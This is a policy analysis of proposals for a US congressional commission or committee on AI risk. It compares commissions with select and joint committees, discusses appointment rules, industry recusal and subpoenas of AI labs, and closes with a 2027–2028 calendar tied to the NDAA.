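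Warnings still create much less pressure than an attack. Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears overstated, and Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

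Baird compares the current moment in AI to the end of the Cold War and to September 11. The Cold War comparison is closer, because no attack had prompted the Aspin-Brown Commission's review of the intelligence agencies. Sponsors should therefore plan for an agenda commission, meaning one formed without a crisis, and expect full adoption of about three in ten of its key proposals. The evidence that agenda commissions have a lower adoption rate than crisis commissions is fairly strong, since Tama and Kirchhoff compared 55 commissions.

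An AI disaster could also happen during the commission's term. The statute could let members publish an emergency report within, say, 60 days of a serious incident, using drafts they had already prepared. Hart-Rudman's experience suggests this would help, but no commission in the record has tested such a clause.

### A commission or a select committee

Several senators want a committee of legislators instead. In September, Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for a bipartisan select committee, which is a special committee for one subject. It would have subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. Ben Ray Luján made a similar request that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

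On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper raised the idea in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for Senate majority leader (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs, which suggests that he would rely more on existing committees. Schumer had 16 public supporters to Van Hollen's six, but most senators had not taken a clear position.

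*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues for a joint committee to address AI that automates AI research. Baird is a senior fellow at the center.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can be a member | What it can do with a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | Legislators and outsiders | Publish a draft |
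| Senate select committee | The Senate | Senators | Send it to the floor, if the Senate grants that power |
| Joint committee | Both chambers | Legislators | Send it to the floor, if both chambers grant that power |
| Private panel | Its funders | Anyone | Publish a draft |

One big advantage of the committee route in 2027 is that the president can't veto it. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so a commission bill would probably need at least four Republican votes and Trump's signature. In 2021, Senate Republicans blocked a bill for a commission on the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and the House created a select committee instead.

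The select committee's main weakness is its unclear jurisdiction. Hickenlooper wrote that it could "complement" existing committees, but he didn't say which bills it would handle. If it handled none, it could hold hearings and make recommendations, much like a commission without outside experts. Slotkin (2026) wants a joint committee with full power over legislation, like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. That would be much more useful, but the chairs of existing committees would have to give up some power, and they have resisted similar requests since 2004.

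A committee of legislators may also find it harder to win over the other party. Hickenlooper presented his proposal partly as a way to make Democrats "the party Americans trust." That may help him persuade fellow Democrats, but it gives Republicans a reason not to take part.

The closest test is the intelligence committees' Joint Inquiry into September 11, whose main proposal made no progress until the 9/11 Commission repeated it. This is one case with several possible explanations, so it is only moderate evidence that outsiders make a proposal easier to accept. It still suggests having a commission develop the advice and a committee act on it. If Congress can create only one, a committee would be better than a commission if it had power over legislation, and probably worse if it didn't.

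Sponsors who fear a veto could also begin with a private panel. Baird says the Markle Foundation, which she then led, did this in 2002, when there was no official commission on September 11. Within six months its task force had a plan for sharing intelligence, and she says the 9/11 Commission later incorporated its recommendations. She is describing her own foundation's work, but her account fits what happened to Hart-Rudman's plan. A panel that started now could give its research to an official commission in 2027.

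### Choosing legislators

There is good but not conclusive evidence that a commission should include a few serving legislators, particularly from the armed services committees. King and Langevin, two of the legislators on the Solarium Commission, were the main reason its proposals moved so quickly. But the AI commission had no legislators and still got 13 provisions into the same defense bill as the Solarium proposals, with help from allies in Congress.

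The legislators should also expect to stay in office. In 2020, Representative Will Hurd helped write a national AI strategy with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. National Journal noted that few other AI strategies had as much direct support from a member of Congress, but that Hurd was about to retire, which could make his proposals harder to pass. The sponsors of a commission that reports in 2028 should avoid legislators who plan to leave that year.

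The appointment rules in the Warner-Rounds bill need to change because they would let a party that controls both chambers choose six of the ten voting members. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would each choose three, and the minority leaders would each choose two. Republicans held both majorities when the senators introduced the bill, and Democrats will hold both in January. The 9/11 Commission, which had five members from each party, is a better model because AI legislation will need Republican votes and a Republican president's signature.

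Appointing equal numbers from each party won't guarantee a balance of views on AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, jointly proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both appeared at a September event called the Pro-Human AI Assembly. Cruz, meanwhile, was working with the Republican leader and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on another bill. If party leaders each appointed people who shared their own views on AI, a bipartisan commission could still fail to represent a large group of legislators whose votes it would need. The leaders should agree on the whole list before they appoint anyone.

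### Company members and recusal

Baird would give AI developers seats on her commission. The ethics bill mentions technology experts but no companies. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, told States Newsroom that developers and other private-sector representatives should take part because the members need to understand the technology.

AI developers can share what they know with a commission as witnesses or paid advisers, or by lending engineers to its staff. A commission on AI risk would spend most of its time on rules for a few companies, so an executive from one of them would have to withdraw from nearly every important vote. Recusal would be even less practical than it was for Eric Schmidt on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The safest rule is to give no vote to anyone who works for an AI developer or owns a large stake in one.

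The evidence for this rule is suggestive. The AI commission and the European expert group both had many industry members, and both stopped short of firm limits on AI, but members from outside industry had also opposed some of those limits. Nobody has compared otherwise similar panels with and without industry members.

Baird argues that AI companies' own warnings should end the debate over whether government must act, because industries do not usually ask for regulation. The warnings are a good reason to investigate. But large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet, so the commission should examine the rules large companies prefer as critically as anyone else's.

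### Getting evidence from the laboratories

A commission on AI risk would need records from a handful of companies, which hold the most important evidence. They know which tests a model failed before release, what their unreleased models can do and how much of their own research AI already performs. Federal agencies have some test results, but not enough for a commission to judge the risks well. The Solarium Commission, by contrast, was studying cyber defenses, where outsiders could describe many of the nation's gaps and hundreds of organizations were willing to talk.

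Subpoena power matters more for a commission on AI risk than for most commissions. Congress has granted it to so few that the evidence is thin, but the experiences of the 9/11 Commission and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission both suggest that a commission should ask for information early and set a deadline. According to PolicyRisk, the House economy bill would let the commission's co-chairs issue subpoenas, and anyone who refused to comply would face the penalties for contempt of Congress. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a case could easily outlast a 13-month commission.

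The commission should make cooperation easy as well as compulsory. Companies could show their most sensitive records in a secure room to staff who have no financial ties to the industry. They could ask the commission to withhold technical details that would help a competitor or an attacker, but not its conclusions about whether their safeguards worked. The commission should also interview current and former employees without company lawyers present, since they gave many of the warnings in September.

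Hickok and Rotenberg criticized Schumer in 2023 for holding off-the-record sessions on AI with senators, and called it a consequential mistake to do so much of the Senate's AI work in private. Their objection is sound for policy debates but weaker for evidence the public could not safely see, such as an unpatched security flaw.

The commission could debate its recommendations in public and close only the sessions on confidential evidence. The Warner-Rounds bill's blanket exemptions from FACA and FOIA are broader than protecting that evidence requires. The commission could also publish which companies provided records and which refused. The National Security Commission on AI was still unanimous after a court opened its meetings, although one case can't show that openness never does harm.

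### From draft text to a successor

Both the Solarium Commission and the AI commission gave Congress finished legislative text, and both got proposals into law within a year. They also had strong allies on the armed services committees, so the text probably explains only part of their success. Drafting takes little effort compared with the rest of a commission's work, so it would be worth doing even if it helped only a little.

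AI law is harder to draft because a definition can become outdated within months. A recent Pentagon provision has the opposite problem, since it requires "governance structures" for AI models without defining them. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress should have explained more. They suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. But opponents could then let a rule lapse by doing nothing. It would be safer to put lasting duties, such as reporting incidents, in the law and let an agency update the technical thresholds.

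The NDAA is still the best vehicle for AI measures. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release had passed as part of it. Some of that legislation was not military. For example, the latest act restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies and authorizes $150 million a year for two years to enforce the rules. This is strong evidence that AI measures can pass in the NDAA, but weaker evidence that a licensing system or a liability law could, because other committees would want to control those.

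The bill also attracts disputes. Shortly before passing the previous version, Congress dropped an attempt to use it to override state AI laws, and Basumallik and colleagues thought the 2027 bill might be used to try again. A commission should ask its allies to keep its proposals separate from that dispute.

Proposals that become law still have to be carried out. In the last NDAA, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, and to report by January 31, 2027. Three months after the first deadline, no public document showed whether the committee existed. A new commission should ask for the report as soon as it is due. Its own proposals should specify staff, funding and briefing dates, which the steering committee lacks.

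The Warner-Rounds bill requires four Cabinet secretaries to assess the commission's final report within 60 days, according to the *Economy of the Future Commission Act Section by Section* from Senator Warner's office. A similar requirement would be useful for a commission on AI risk if it covered the secretaries of defense, energy and homeland security, because their assessments would show early which agencies planned to resist the recommendations.

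When the commission closes, a successor body should take over, funded for at least two years by donors who don't invest in AI. The 9/11 Commission's former members kept promoting the proposals that hadn't been carried out until a new majority in Congress wanted them, while Graham and Talent's center achieved little. The evidence therefore supports creating a successor only moderately, and a successor works best if it has allies in office.

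### Where the comparison with cybersecurity fails

The Solarium Commission studied a subject on which few legislators had firm views, but by 2026 many members of Congress had already taken positions on AI. The bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. In June, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a panel of House Democrats, refused to support a draft of the bill (*STATEMENT*, 2026). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want powerful models to have a kill switch, while Johnson thinks the companies can regulate themselves.

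This makes unanimity harder and perhaps less valuable, because members might reach it by avoiding the main disputes. The 9/11 Commission's approach of settling the facts first could help. Members who disagree about licensing could still agree on what the leading models can do, which safeguards have failed and which agencies could respond. If they still disagreed on policy, they could publish two versions of a bill and explain which facts would favor each.

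AI also changes faster than most subjects a commission studies. Companies release new frontier models many times a year, so a model the commission tests in its first month might be obsolete by its last. The same could easily happen at the Pentagon, which has until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

A commission could deal with this by giving the date and model for every technical finding and repeating its most important tests about two months before the final report. It should also say in advance what results would change its recommendations. For example, it might recommend voluntary testing unless a model can complete a specified amount of AI research without human help. None of the earlier commissions had to do this, so there is little evidence on whether legislators would follow conditional advice.

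### The objection that a commission would delay action

Some people who worry about AI risk may see a commission as a way to avoid passing a law. Congress had already spent two years discussing AI when the House task force reported in December 2024. The task force called it unreasonable to expect immediate congressional action, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. The Center for AI Policy responded to the report that the country needed "decisive action" more than careful analysis. Almost two years after the report, Congress still had not passed a broad AI law.

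The danger may be greatest with AI systems that improve themselves. Hickenlooper wants Congress to consider banning AI self-improvement, and Van Hollen supports a ban. If either is right about the risk, a final report in 2028 could come too late.

Interim reports can reduce the delay. Congress enacted many of the AI commission's early recommendations before its final report, but those were mostly small workforce measures. Interim reports are less likely to help with a disputed question such as a ban, because members will need the most time for it.

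Sponsors should keep existing bills moving while the commission works. Baird agrees at least in part, since she wants government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. The California experts' report was useful largely because a bill was ready for it. Dropping a bill in exchange for a commission is a poor trade, unless the bill had no chance of passing anyway.

### A calendar for 2027 and 2028

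If Congress created the commission on March 1, 2027, the Warner-Rounds deadlines would require congressional leaders to appoint the members by April 15. The interim report would be due on October 1 and the final report on April 1, 2028.

That would probably be a little late for the defense bill. The House and Senate committees usually start writing it in the spring, and both had written their versions of the latest one by July 2026. The Solarium Commission reported on March 11, 2020, which gave the Senate committee about three months to work with its proposals. A final report with bill text would therefore need to come out by around March 15, 2028. A later proposal could still get in as a floor amendment, but that would require dozens of separate clearances.

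The commission would also have to shut down too soon, by July 30, 2028, about four months before Congress usually settles the final text. The following calendar corrects both problems.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The commission becomes law |
| April 15, 2027 | Leaders finish appointing members |
| May 2027 | Members meet and send their first requests to AI companies |
| September 1, 2027 | First recommendations, with bill text |
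| December 2027 | Congress passes the NDAA for fiscal year 2028 |
| January 2028 | Staff repeat the main tests on the newest models |
| March 1, 2028 | Final report, with text that the members have approved |
| May to July 2028 | Committees write the NDAA for fiscal year 2029 |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election |
| December 2028 | Congress passes the NDAA for fiscal year 2029 |
| January 20, 2029 | The next president takes office |
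| June 2029 | The commission closes and its successor takes over |

The dates for the defense bills are estimates, because Congress often runs late.

The September report would meet Baird's six-month deadline only if the commission started quickly, because setup alone can take six months. The sponsors should choose an executive director and find office space before the bill passes. Even then, the members would have only about four months, so the first batch should be short. It would also arrive after the committees had written the 2028 bill. An ally could add a general provision on AI reporting to that bill in the summer, and negotiators could then use the commission's text to strengthen it.

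The final report would come out during the presidential primaries, eight months before the election. The Iraq Study Group's report appeared almost two years before an election, but eight months is still early enough for the eventual nominees to adopt some of the proposals. The commission could then brief both campaigns and, after the inauguration, the new administration.

The schedule has little slack. The Solarium Commission needed eleven months of work, and even a fast start takes about two months, so a bill creating a similar commission would have to become law by mid-February 2027 for the commission to report by March 15, 2028. The calendar above allows twelve months, which is enough only if preparations begin before the bill passes. If sponsors create the commission through the defense bill that Congress is due to pass in December 2027, a 13-month deadline would fall in January 2029,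 after the election and the next defense bill.
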